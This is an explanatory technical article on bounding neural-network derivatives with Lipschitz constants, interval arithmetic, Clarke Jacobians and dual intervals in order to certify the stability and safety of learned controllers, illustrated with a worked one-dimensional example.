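# Lipschitz and Clarke-Jacobian analysis of neural networks for certifying learned controllers

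## Why proofs about neural controllers need bounds on derivatives

Lipschitz and Clarke-Jacobian analysis is a family of methods for bounding how fast a neural network's output can change as its input changes. The bounds are guaranteed to hold over a whole region of inputs. Control engineers are among the main users of these bounds, because neural networks increasingly control machines, and someone may have to prove that a machine will not crash, overheat or tip over.

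A controller is a rule that turns the state of a physical system, called the plant, into a command for it. The plant might be a quadrotor, a car or a power grid. A thermostat is a simple controller whose rule anyone can read. A learned controller is a neural network whose weights come from training, and a person reading those weights can learn almost nothing about what the system will do. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2026) lists robotics, autonomous driving and aerospace among the fields that use learned controllers.

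### The closed loop and what one may want to prove about it

Let x stand for the state of the plant, a list of n numbers such as positions, speeds and angles, and let u stand for the control input, a list of m numbers such as motor torques. The plant follows an equation ẋ = f(x, u), in which ẋ is the rate of change of the state. The controller (many authors say "policy") is a function u = π(x). Putting the second equation into the first gives

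ẋ = f(x, π(x)),

which is the form that Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, work with. This combined system is the closed loop. It has no free input left, so apart from outside disturbances the starting state fixes everything that follows. Many papers use discrete time instead, with a next state f(x, π(x)) in place of a rate of change. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write that expression as a single map g(x), since plant and controller now form one function.

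The simplest requirement is that the state stays in a safe set, such as all positions at least a metre from a wall. A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it for all future time. Reach-avoid properties also require the state to reach a goal set. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines them over a fixed number of time steps. Every starting state must lead into the goal set at some step, and no trajectory may touch the unsafe set at any step. The unsafe set can change between steps, for example when it represents another moving vehicle. An equilibrium, or resting point of the system, is stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. The usual proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the equilibrium. Everywhere else, V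 is positive and decreases at each step, so that V(g(x)) < V(x).

Each of these is a claim about all of the infinitely many starting states in some region. A simulation follows one starting state for a finite time. It can disprove a property by finding a trajectory that hits the wall, but even a million good runs don't show what happens from the states in between, and no ordinary run can prove a claim about all future time.

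*Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) shows that controllers with high average scores can still fail from some starting states, even in very simple systems. It studies two standard benchmarks, a pendulum that the controller has to hold upright and a cart that has to swing up a pole. From some starting states, the system behaves badly for a very long time, and in some cases forever, in a periodic orbit. The paper uses computer-assisted proofs to show that these trajectories exist, which rules out rounding error. Most of the cases involve short symbolic formulas that imitate a trained network. Deep networks had fewer, though the paper proves one periodic orbit for a deep network too. The results are therefore only weak evidence about how often neural controllers fail, but they are rather strong evidence that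 a high average score cannot replace a proof.

Extending a conclusion from one state to nearby states requires a bound on how quickly the relevant quantities change. Suppose a safety margin equals 0.3 at one state and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Then the margin is positive at every state less than 0.15 away. Without that bound, the value 0.3 implies nothing about any other state. For the plant, such bounds usually come from applying calculus to known equations, but they are harder to obtain for the network.

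### ReLU networks, Jacobians and Lipschitz constants

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. In the notation of Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, it starts from x⁰ = x, computes

xᵏ = φ(Wₖxᵏ⁻¹ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, l,

and returns Wₗ₊₁xˡ + bₗ₊₁. The matrices Wₖ and the vectors bₖ hold the numbers that training adjusts, and φ is an activation function that acts on each entry separately. In a ReLU network, φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v). It passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero. A unit is on when its input is positive and off when its input is negative.

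The Jacobian of a function with several inputs and outputs is the matrix of its first partial derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. For a ReLU network the matrix has a simple form. As long as no unit switches, each unit just multiplies its input by 1 or by 0, and the Jacobian is the product

J = Wₗ₊₁ Dₗ Wₗ ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where Dₖ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of layer k that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The record of which units are on is the activation pattern. A network with 64 hidden units has 2⁶⁴ conceivable patterns, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so nobody can simply go through them all. And where the input to some unit is exactly zero, the network can have a kink at which the ordinary derivative does not exist; the Clarke Jacobian takes its place there.

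A Lipschitz constant condenses all this into one number. It is a number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y, or in words, a ceiling on the ratio of output change to input change. If the inequality holds for all inputs whatever, L is a global constant. If it holds for all pairs in a stated region, L is local to that region, and Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, reserve the name "local Lipschitz constant" for the smallest L that works there. The link with the Jacobian is close. On a convex region, the smallest L for a differentiable function is the largest size that its Jacobian attains, or approaches, in that region. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state this for functions with one output, and it carries over to several.

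Local Lipschitz constants can be far smaller than global ones. ReLU has a global constant of 1, but its local constant on the negative numbers is 0 because its output does not change there. A controller whose output changes sharply near an obstacle may respond much more gradually in open space, and a proof about open space should not have to use the larger constant needed near the obstacle. When Xu and Sivaranjani shrank the input region towards a single point in their experiments, their local bounds approached the norm of the Jacobian at that point.

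The value of L also depends on the norm used to measure the size of a change. For example, a function that adds its ten inputs has L = 10 under the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change in any single input. Moving all ten inputs by 1 is then a change of size 1, and it moves the output by 10. Under the ℓ₂ norm, or Euclidean length, the same move has size √10, so L = √10 ≈ 3.16. Under the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of absolute changes, L = 1. A Lipschitz constant is therefore incomplete unless its norm is stated. In this field, the ℓ₂ norm is the most common choice for smooth energy-like arguments, while ℓ∞ suits box-shaped regions.

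The oldest way to find L for a network is to multiply the constants of its layers. If one function stretches differences by at most a factor A and the next by at most B, the two in sequence stretch them by at most AB. For a linear layer in the ℓ₂ norm, the factor is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is its largest singular value. ReLU has factor 1. The product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices is therefore a valid global constant, and a computer can find it quickly even for a very large network.

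The trouble is how loose it can be. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, no biases, and the weights

W₁ = [10, 0; 0, 0.1] and W₂ = [0.1, 10],

with a semicolon between the rows. Its output is 0.1·ReLU(10x₁) + 10·ReLU(0.1x₂), which simplifies to ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). The Jacobian is largest when both units are on; it is then [1, 1], with length √2, so the true constant is about 1.41. The spectral norm of W₁ is 10 and that of W₂ is just over 10, so the product is just over 100. It is too large by a factor of about 70. The first layer magnifies x₁ and the second layer magnifies the unit that carries x₂, and no signal passes through both magnifications. The product bound has no way to register this, because each layer enters it as a single number with the directions thrown away.

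The product bound gets looser with depth because the factors multiply. The survey by Luo and colleagues reports a calculation by Virmaux and Scaman for wide layers whose directions of greatest stretch are random and independent. Accounting for the misalignment between these directions reduces the bound by a factor of roughly π for each pair of adjacent layers, or π⁹ (nearly 30,000) for ten layers. Trained layers are not independent, so this figure is only an indication. The product bound is also loose because, as Syed and Hu point out, it holds for any activation function with Lipschitz constant 1 and so does not use the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1.

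Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the network's size. In practice, researchers look for bounds that are tighter than the product and faster to compute than the exact constant.

### Static analysis and interval arithmetic

Static analysis derives facts about all runs of a program on a set of inputs without executing it on each input. It applies directly to neural networks because they are very regular programs, made of multiplications, additions and maxima. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea behind abstract interpretation, a broad form of static analysis. The analyst encloses the possible inputs in a simple shape and follows the enclosure through the layers. The shape may be a box, a zonotope (the image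 of a box under a linear map, possibly shifted) or a general polytope, in order of increasing accuracy and decreasing speed.

An analysis is sound if the set it computes always contains the true set. A sound analysis can prove safety, because if the computed set of future states misses the wall, the true set does too. If the computed set touches the wall, the plant may be in danger or the computed set may be too large, and it takes further work to tell which. Computational limits often lead engineers to settle for verifiers that are sound but incomplete in this sense, according to *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025). The software that Li and colleagues describe can therefore return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

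The simplest enclosure is an interval, and interval arithmetic is the set of rules for computing with intervals in place of numbers. To add two intervals, add the lower ends and add the upper ends:

[1, 2] + [−1, 3] = [0, 5].

The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. For [1, 2] × [−1, 3], these products are −1, 3, −2 and 6, so the result is [−2, 6]. Subtraction reverses the second interval, [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], and ReLU acts on each endpoint separately. These rules are enough to propagate a box of states through an entire ReLU network. Zhou and colleagues also round every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up, so the enclosure remains sound despite the computer's rounding errors.

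Each single operation on separate variables is exact. The loss comes from chaining them. Let x lie in [0, 1] and evaluate x − x. The answer is 0 for every x, but the rule for subtraction gives

[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

The rule treats the two intervals as independent even though they stand for the same number, so it allows the first x to be 1 while the second is 0. This is called the dependency problem, and it arises whenever a variable appears more than once in a calculation. In a network, every input appears once for each unit in the first layer.

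In interval arithmetic, algebraically equal formulas can give different bounds. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) has an example with two inputs that both range over [−1, 1]. Written as (x₁ + x₂)², the expression has the enclosure [0, 4], which is exact. Expanded to x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², it has the enclosure [0, 1] + [−2, 2] + [0, 1] = [−2, 4], which includes negative values even though a square cannot be negative. The choice of form can determine whether a proof succeeds. Harapanahalli and colleagues evaluate an expression that must never be positive. One form gives [−5.75, 1.5], which does not rule out positive values, while an algebraically equal form gives [−5, 0], which does.

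Splitting the region into smaller pieces helps. Cutting [0, 1] into a thousand equal pieces and evaluating x − x on each shrinks the result to [−0.001, 0.001]. However, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of states, so cutting each of ten coordinates into ten pieces makes ten billion boxes. In some cases, splitting never succeeds, no matter how small the pieces are.

### A running example

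One such case is small enough to check by hand. The plant has a single state and obeys

ẋ = x + u.

Left alone, with u = 0, it is unstable: any deviation from zero grows like eᵗ. The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden units,

u = −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x).

When x is positive or zero, ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so u = −2x. When x is negative, ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so u = 2·(−x) = −2x. The network therefore computes u = −2x for every x, with no kink, and the closed loop is ẋ = x − 2x = −x. Every trajectory decays to zero like e⁻ᵗ, so the system is stable.

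Suppose a controller's first layer sends x to x and −x, which pass through two ReLU units to a second layer with weights −2 and 2. A person can quickly see that this network computes −2x, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. An analyser that works only from the layers and multiplies their norms gets √2 × 2√2 = 4. The slope would have magnitude 4 if both units were on at once, but no input turns both on.

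Now try to prove stability with intervals for the values alone. Take the states from 0 to r, for some small positive r. Interval arithmetic gives ReLU(x) in [0, r] and ReLU(−x) = 0, hence u in [−2r, 0], which is exactly right. Adding the plant's own term gives ẋ in [0, r] + [−2r, 0] = [−2r, r]. The true range is [−r, 0]. The upper end of the computed interval is positive, so the analysis cannot exclude that the state moves away from zero, and this remains so however small r is. The culprit is the dependency problem again, this time between plant and controller: x enters once directly and once through u. (Away from zero the method does work. For x between 0.9 and 1 it gives ẋ in [−1.1, −0.8], which proves that the state is falling.)

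*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) gives an example of the same problem with two states. The closed loop is linear with matrix [−2, 1; −2, −5], and it is stable because the eigenvalues are −3 and −4. An analysis that bounds the plant and the controller separately and then connects the two bounds fails to capture this stability, but one that first combines them into the closed loop does capture it.

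Derivatives let us combine the plant and the controller, because their slopes can be added before multiplying by x. In the running example, the closed loop has slope 1 + π′(x), where π′ is the slope of the controller. Suppose an analyser proves that π′ lies between a and b for all states in some interval around zero. The closed loop then has a slope of at most 1 + b in that interval. The state's rate of change is zero at x = 0, so if b is below −1, the rate is negative for every positive x in the interval and positive for every negative x. All these states move towards zero at least as fast as e^((1+b)t). The controller's true slope is −2, which is well below −1.

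Even the exact Lipschitz constant would not be enough here, because it limits the size of the controller's reaction but does not give its direction. The controllers u = −2x and u = +2x both have Lipschitz constant 2, but the second would turn the closed loop into ẋ = 3x, and the state would grow without bound. Much of the work on closed loops therefore bounds the Jacobian entry by entry, with signs, and uses a single Lipschitz constant where only size matters.

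The same reasoning applies to systems with several states. The Jacobian of the closed loop is ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)·J, where J is the Jacobian of the network. A static analysis bounds J over a region, typically by an interval matrix, which is the set of all matrices whose entries lie within given intervals. The engineer inserts that bound into a condition on the closed loop that implies the desired property if it holds throughout the region, then checks the condition for every matrix the bound allows. Harapanahalli and colleagues have done this for a quadrotor model with ten states. In the one-dimensional example, each of these two steps takes one line, and the proof depends entirely on whether an analyser that works from the two ReLU units can obtain an upper bound below −1 for the slope.

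## The Clarke Jacobian: a derivative for functions with kinks

Both ReLU units in the running example's controller switch at x = 0, the state where the plant should come to rest. A proof that uses the controller's slope around that state needs a definition of slope that works where units switch. Francis Clarke introduced the usual definition in 1975.

### Limits of nearby Jacobians

A function is locally Lipschitz if every point has a neighbourhood on which some Lipschitz constant holds. By Rademacher's theorem, such a function is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the points without a derivative have total length zero on a line, total area zero in a plane, and so on. Every kink therefore has differentiable points arbitrarily close to it. The Clarke Jacobian of f at x collects the limits of the ordinary Jacobian J_f along such points:

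∂f(x) = co { lim J_f(xₖ) : xₖ → x, with f differentiable at every xₖ }.

To compute it, take a sequence of differentiable points that converges to x and evaluate the Jacobian at each of them. If these matrices converge, keep the limit. Do the same for all other sequences, then take the convex hull (written co), which adds every weighted average of the limits. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, illustrate the definition with ReLU at 0. Points to the right of 0 have slope 1 and points to the left have slope 0, so these are the only possible limits, and

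∂ReLU(0) = co{0, 1} = [0, 1].

The absolute value has slope −1 on the left and 1 on the right, so its Clarke Jacobian at 0 is [−1, 1]. At any point other than 0, both functions have a single slope, so each Clarke Jacobian contains only that slope.

A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces. Its Clarke Jacobian at x is the convex hull of finitely many matrices, one for each piece whose region touches x. A region counts only if it has an interior. In the running example, both units have input zero only at x = 0, and a single point has no interior, so it adds no matrix of its own. The maximum of several numbers behaves the same way. At a tie, its Clarke Jacobian is the convex hull of the derivatives that each pick one of the tied entries (Boustany, 2024, *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*).

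The set is nonempty, convex, closed and bounded. It also varies upper semicontinuously with x, meaning that the Clarke Jacobians at points close to x lie inside a slight enlargement of the one at x. For example, the set [0, 1] for ReLU at 0 already contains the slopes on both sides. *Black-Box Followers, White-Box Leaders* (2026) takes these properties from Clarke's book.

As Khan and Barton note, the Clarke Jacobian of a continuously differentiable function contains only the ordinary Jacobian. Being differentiable at a single point is not enough for this. For example, the function x²·sin(1/x), set to 0 at x = 0, has derivative 0 there, but its slopes nearby keep swinging between about −1 and 1, so its Clarke Jacobian at 0 is all of [−1, 1]. Laurel and colleagues say that differentiability at the point is enough, which is not true in general but is true for ReLU networks, because a function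 made of finitely many linear pieces is differentiable only where all the pieces that meet have the same slope.

### Two facts that turn slopes into guarantees

The Clarke Jacobian determines the local Lipschitz constant. On an open convex region X,

L(f, X) = sup { ‖G‖ : G ∈ ∂f(x), x ∈ X },

where ‖G‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix G stretches a vector, in whichever norms L uses. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved this equality for functions that have kinks and several outputs. One half is easy. At a differentiable point, the Jacobian is a limit of ratios of output change to input change, and none of those ratios exceeds L. Taking limits and averages cannot push the norm above L either. The other half follows from adding up the slopes along the straight line between two points.

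That line has to stay inside the region, so convexity matters, although Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem for any open set. For example, the network 10·ReLU(x − 1) − 10·ReLU(x − 1.1) is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 1.1 and stays there. If the region consists of the intervals (0, 1) and (1.1, 2), which leave out the ramp, the slope is 0 everywhere in it. Yet two points on either side of the gap can differ by 1 in output and by little more than 0.1 in input, so the Lipschitz constant is 10. The region also has to be open. On the closed interval [−1, 0], ReLU is constant and L = 0, but the Clarke Jacobian at the endpoint 0 includes the slope 1 from outside the interval. The boxes that verifiers use are convex, and including their boundaries can only make the bound larger, so it remains valid.

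A Lipschitz constant discards signs, and the running example showed that signs can decide stability. The mean-value inclusion keeps them. For any two points x and y,

f(y) − f(x) = M(y − x)

for some matrix M in the convex hull of all the Clarke Jacobians on the segment from x to y. Take the absolute value between −1 and 2. The output changes by 2 − 1 = 1 while the input changes by 3, so M = 1/3. No ordinary slope of this function equals 1/3, but the Clarke Jacobian at the kink contains it.

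For functions with one output, a single point on the segment always gives the right slope, and *Introduction to Nonsmooth Analysis and Optimization* (2020) uses this version to prove its chain rule. With several outputs, one point may not be enough, even for a smooth function. For example, as t runs from 0 to 2π, the point (cos t, sin t) goes once round a circle, so its total change is zero. Its velocity is never zero, so only an average of velocities at different values of t gives M = 0.

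*Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) gives a formula that shows where M comes from. For a large class of functions that includes all ReLU networks, the change in output along a path is the integral of an element of the Clarke Jacobian times the path's velocity, whichever element is chosen at each kink. On a straight segment from x to y, the velocity is the constant y − x, so it factors out of the integral, leaving an average of Clarke Jacobian elements along the segment, which is M.

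An interval matrix is convex, so if it contains every Clarke Jacobian in a box, it also contains M for every pair of points in the box. The stability argument for the running example, which uses bounds on the controller's slope near zero, therefore also works with Clarke slopes, even if the network has kinks there.

### Why the calculus rules weaken to containment

Ordinary derivatives obey exact rules, such as (f + g)′ = f′ + g′. For Clarke Jacobians, most of these rules only say that the true set lies inside the set that the rule produces. Laurel and colleagues list the containments, which go back to Clarke:

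- Sum: ∂(f + g)(x) ⊆ ∂f(x) + ∂g(x), where the right side contains every sum of an element of ∂f(x) and an element of ∂g(x).
- Product: ∂(f·g)(x) ⊆ f(x)·∂g(x) + g(x)·∂f(x).
- Cartesian product, which stacks two functions into one with more outputs: ∂(f, g)(x) lies inside the set of matrices with an element of ∂f(x) on top and an element of ∂g(x) below.

In each of the following cases the containment is strict.

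| Operation at x = 0 | True Clarke Jacobian | Set from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + (−ReLU(x)), which equals 0 | {0} | [−1, 1] |
| (1 + abs(x))·(1 − abs(x)), which equals 1 − x² | {0} | [−2, 2] |
| The pair ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) | Segment from (1, 0) to (0, −1) | Rectangle [0, 1] × [−1, 0] |

Each time, the rule combines slopes that no single sequence produces together. In the first row, a sequence that approaches 0 from the right gives ReLU the slope 1 and −ReLU the slope −1, and a sequence from the left gives both the slope 0, so the two slopes always cancel. But the rule combines every slope of the first function with every slope of the second, including 1 with 0. This is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic, with slopes in place of values. If at most one of the functions has a kink at the point, the other has only one slope there, so the sum rule is exact.

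The pair in the last row is the first layer of the running controller. Its second layer multiplies the two slopes by −2 and 2 and adds them. On the true segment, whose points are (t, t − 1) for t between 0 and 1, the resulting slope is −2t + 2(t − 1) = −2 for every t. On the rectangle, it ranges from −4 at the corner (1, −1), where both units are on, to 0 at the corner (0, 0), where both are off. An analysis that stacks the two units by the rule therefore loses the information that the slope is exactly −2 before it reaches the second layer.

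A containment is still enough for a proof, because the analysis stays sound when the set is too large. The chain rule also gives only a containment in some cases. Laurel and colleagues use it as an equality when the outer function is smooth. When the outer function has kinks and the inner one is smooth, *Introduction to Nonsmooth Analysis and Optimization* gives a containment in general. This becomes an equality if the outer function is regular, as all convex functions are, or if the inner function's derivative maps onto the whole output space.

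An ordinary Jacobian can be computed column by column, by differentiating with respect to each variable while holding the others fixed, but this method can fail for the Clarke Jacobian. In the appendix to *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, Laurel and colleagues credit Khan and Barton with pointing out that, in general, neither the set assembled from partial Clarke derivatives nor the true Clarke Jacobian contains the other. The dangerous error is to leave out true derivatives, as happens for min(|x₁|, |x₂|) at the origin. With x₂ fixed at 0, the function is zero for every x₁, so the partial Clarke derivative with respect to x₁ is {0}, and by symmetry so is the other. But at points off the axes, arbitrarily close to the origin, the gradient takes the values (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), so the true Clarke set at the origin is the whole diamond with those four corners.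 A program that assembled the partial derivatives would wrongly conclude that the function is flat there. For |x₁ − x₂| at the origin, the assembled set is too large, because the partial derivatives give a full square and the true set is only one of its diagonals. Bounding the ordinary partial derivatives at all differentiable points in a neighbourhood avoids leaving out true derivatives, because the bounds then cover the gradients off the axes.

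The gradients of the component functions at a point may not determine the Clarke Jacobian there. Horta and Roshchina (2011), in *An algorithm for computing an element of the Clarke generalized Jacobian*, make this point about functions built from maxima. For example, the components of (|x₁|, |x₁|) and (|x₁|, |x₁ + x₂²|) have identical gradients at the origin. The components of the first pair always rise or fall together in x₁, but in the thin region where x₁ lies between −x₂² and 0, the first component of the second pair falls while the second rises. A safety proof needs a bound on all elements of the Clarke Jacobian, but many numerical methods need only one. *Evaluating an Element of the Clarke Generalized Jacobian* presents a way to find one for functions composed of absolute values and smooth functions.

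### What automatic differentiation returns at the equilibrium

Engineers usually get a network's Jacobian from automatic differentiation, the method by which libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow apply the chain rule to a program one operation at a time. The library needs some number s for the slope of ReLU at 0, and both of these libraries use s = 0. For the running controller u = −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), the chain rule at x = 0 gives

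−2·s + 2·s·(−1) = −4s.

The true slope is −2. Every nearby slope is −2 as well, so the Clarke Jacobian at 0 is {−2}.

A standard stability test approximates the closed loop near its equilibrium by a linear system and checks whether that system decays. Here the linear system is ẋ = (1 − 4s)x. With s = 0 it becomes ẋ = x, which grows like eᵗ, so the controller fails the test even though the real closed loop decays like e⁻ᵗ. With s = 1 it becomes ẋ = −3x, which decays, but at three times the true rate. With s = 1/2 it becomes ẋ = −x, which is correct, but the same choice gives the wrong answer if the controller passes its two signals through a second, redundant layer of ReLU units. The chain rule then gives −4s² as the controller's derivative, which is −1 for s = 1/2, so the linearised closed loop neither grows nor decays.

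The same failure occurs with other ways of writing a simple function. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for which PyTorch returns the slope 2 at 0. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, write it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and get 0. The failure also occurs when the function has a real kink. Boustany's example, 2·ReLU(x) − ⅓·ReLU(−x), has the Clarke Jacobian [1/3, 2] at 0, but automatic differentiation returns 0, which is not the function's slope anywhere near that point.

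This can easily happen in control, where a designer may leave out the biases so that the controller gives zero command at the origin. Every unit then has an input of exactly zero at that state. With s = 0, each diagonal matrix Dₖ in the product formula for the Jacobian is zero, so the software returns a zero Jacobian whatever the weights are. Linearising the closed loop with this Jacobian gives the same result as linearising the plant without a controller. Jordan and Dimakis give a condition on the weights, general position, that rules out such errors. The running controller violates it because two units switch at the same point of a one-dimensional input.

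### Dini derivatives, subgradients and conservative Jacobians

Several other generalised derivatives appear in work on control and optimisation, and they can disagree with Clarke's at a kink.

A Dini derivative measures change from the point x itself in a chosen direction v. The upper Dini derivative is the largest limit (the limit superior) of (f(x + tv) − f(x))/t as t shrinks to zero from above. Clarke's directional derivative, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) takes as its starting point, also varies the base point. It is the largest limit of (f(y + tv) − f(y))/t as y approaches x and t shrinks to zero from above. For −|x| at 0, the Dini derivative to the right is −1, the slope at which the function falls from its peak. The Clarke derivative to the right is +1, because the function rises as you move right from base points slightly to the left of the peak. The Dini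 derivative is therefore sharper at the point itself, while the Clarke derivative also accounts for nearby points. This difference comes up again for barrier functions with kinks.

The convex subdifferential of f at x is the set of slopes g for which the line, or plane, through (x, f(x)) with slope g never rises above the graph. Khan and Barton note that it equals the Clarke set for convex functions, and both are [−1, 1] for |x| at 0. For −|x| at 0, the subdifferential is empty because no such line exists, while the Clarke set is still [−1, 1]. Trained controllers are rarely convex, so the subdifferential is of little use for them.

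Bolte and Pauwels took a different route and asked what automatic differentiation does compute, given that its answers can fall outside the Clarke set. Their answer is an element of a conservative field, or conservative Jacobian when the function has several outputs. Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros (2025), in *Policy Optimization for Unknown Systems using Differentiable Model Predictive Control*, give a compact definition. A conservative Jacobian 𝒥 of f assigns to each point a nonempty set of matrices. The sets stay bounded near every point, and limits of their elements stay inside them. Along every absolutely continuous curve x(t), the chain rule

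d/dt f(x(t)) = V·ẋ(t)

holds for every V in 𝒥(x(t)), at almost every time t.

For the running controller, one conservative Jacobian is {−2} at every x other than 0 and [−4, 0] at x = 0, the set of values of −4s for s between 0 and 1. The chain rule still holds with the extra slopes at 0. A curve that crosses 0 spends no time there, and a curve that rests at 0 has ẋ = 0, so Vẋ = 0 for every V in [−4, 0].

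Conservative Jacobians obey the chain rule exactly, so multiplying those of composed functions gives a conservative Jacobian of the composition. Zuliani and colleagues rely on this to tune controllers that choose each command by solving an optimisation problem over predicted future states. Such controllers also have kinks, and the method handled a quadcopter model with 12 states. The drawback is that a conservative Jacobian can be larger than the Clarke Jacobian. A function can have many conservative Jacobians, and Bolte and Pauwels proved that the convex hull of each one contains the Clarke Jacobian. At an isolated point, a conservative Jacobian can be arbitrarily larger. For example, the constant function 0 has a conservative Jacobian that equals {0} everywhere except at the origin, where it is [−100, 100].

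An element of a conservative Jacobian at a single point may therefore be useless for describing the function there. But an analysis that encloses every value the chain rule could return in a region still gives a sound, though possibly loose, bound, because the integral behind the mean-value inclusion works for conservative Jacobians just as it does for Clarke's.

### Whether the kinks can be ignored

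Kinks have measure zero, and an algorithm computing a Lipschitz constant can leave them out and search only the linear pieces. Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021) explain why in *LipBaB*: a norm is convex, so its maximum over the Clarke Jacobian, a convex set, occurs at an extreme point, and these extreme points are limits of ordinary Jacobians. The largest norm over the differentiable points of an open region therefore equals the largest norm over all its points.

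The argument fails for linearisation, which evaluates the Jacobian at a single state. A single state has measure zero, so a guarantee about almost all states does not cover it. At x = 0.001 the controller's computed slope is the correct −2, but at x = 0 it is −4s. If the function has a real kink at the equilibrium, no single matrix describes it there, and the analysis has to use the whole Clarke set. In several dimensions, it is not enough for each matrix in the set to be stable, because switching between two stable linear systems can make the state grow.

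A guarantee that excludes a set of measure zero is also weaker on a computer, which can represent only finitely many numbers. Any finite set has measure zero, so the guarantee can hold even if there are errors at every input the machine can store. Lee and colleagues construct a program for a straight line on which automatic differentiation is wrong at every such input. They then study how common these errors are for real networks, taking derivatives with respect to the parameters for a fixed input, as in training.

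For networks with a separate bias at every unit, Lee and colleagues prove that automatic differentiation gives the correct derivative wherever one exists. Where none exists, it gives an element of the Clarke set, as long as s is 0 or 1. The fraction of representable parameter settings at which the network has a kink is at most n/|𝕄|, where n is the total number of kinks in the activation functions and |𝕄| is the number of values a parameter can take. The proof counts these settings, using the fact that once all the other parameters are fixed, at most one value of a unit's bias puts that unit on its kink. For 10,000 ReLU units, the bound is about two in a million with 32-bit parameters and about 15% with 16-bit parameters. In general, the bound cannot be improved by more than a factor of two. For networks without biases, correctness is no longer guaranteed, though for ordinary layers a similar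 bound limits how often errors occur.

These results are much less reassuring for control than for training. A stability test needs derivatives with respect to the state. Adding biases to the running controller and setting them to zero does not change the answer of −4s. The count also gives every parameter setting equal weight, but designers and training procedures favour special values such as zero.

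It also assumes exact arithmetic. Lee and colleagues report sampling experiments by Bertoin and colleagues (2021), who looked for parameter settings at which s = 0 and s = 1 give different derivatives on some training example. They found none with 64-bit arithmetic, but with 32 or 16 bits a large share of the sampled settings was often affected, and in some cases all of them were.

Boustany ran similar experiments on MaxPool, a layer in image networks that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. MaxPool has a kink wherever two values tie for largest, which is common in pictures with uniform areas. He compared a program that assigns the whole derivative to the first tied entry with one that spreads it evenly over the tied entries, and counted differences above a threshold meant to exclude rounding noise. He tested VGG11, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR10 images with 1,000 random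 parameter settings.

| Precision | Parameter settings affected | Batches of images affected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 100% |
| 32 bits | 100% | 46.67% |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% |

The middle column counts a setting if even one batch in the whole collection is affected, so it makes the problem look worse than it is. Training with one program rather than the other made no difference to accuracy. The thresholds are a judgement call, and neither Boustany nor Lee and colleagues studied controllers. Still, the ties in these images come from regularities in the data, such as neighbouring pixels of the same colour, and a controller whose units all switch at its target state has a similar regularity. Moving to 64 bits does not remove the controller's regularity, because every floating-point format represents zero exactly.

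## Dual intervals: bounding the Clarke Jacobian in forward passes

Automatic differentiation returns one slope at one state, and that slope can be wrong at a kink. A proof about a region needs bounds on all the Clarke slopes in that region. Dual intervals give these bounds by running forward-mode automatic differentiation on intervals instead of numbers.

### Dual numbers

A dual number has the form a + bε, where a and b are real numbers and ε is a symbol with the property ε² = 0. The part a carries a value and the part b carries a derivative. To add two dual numbers, add the parts separately. To multiply them, expand the brackets:

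(a + bε)(c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε + bdε².

The last term vanishes. If a and c are the values of two functions at some point, and b and d are their derivatives there, then ad + bc is the derivative of the product. The multiplication rule therefore contains the product rule of calculus. Division contains the quotient rule in the same way, with (bc − ad)/c² as the derivative part of (a + bε)/(c + dε). For a smooth function g, such as the sine or the exponential, the rule is

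g(a + bε) = g(a) + g′(a)·b·ε,

and the factor b makes it the chain rule.

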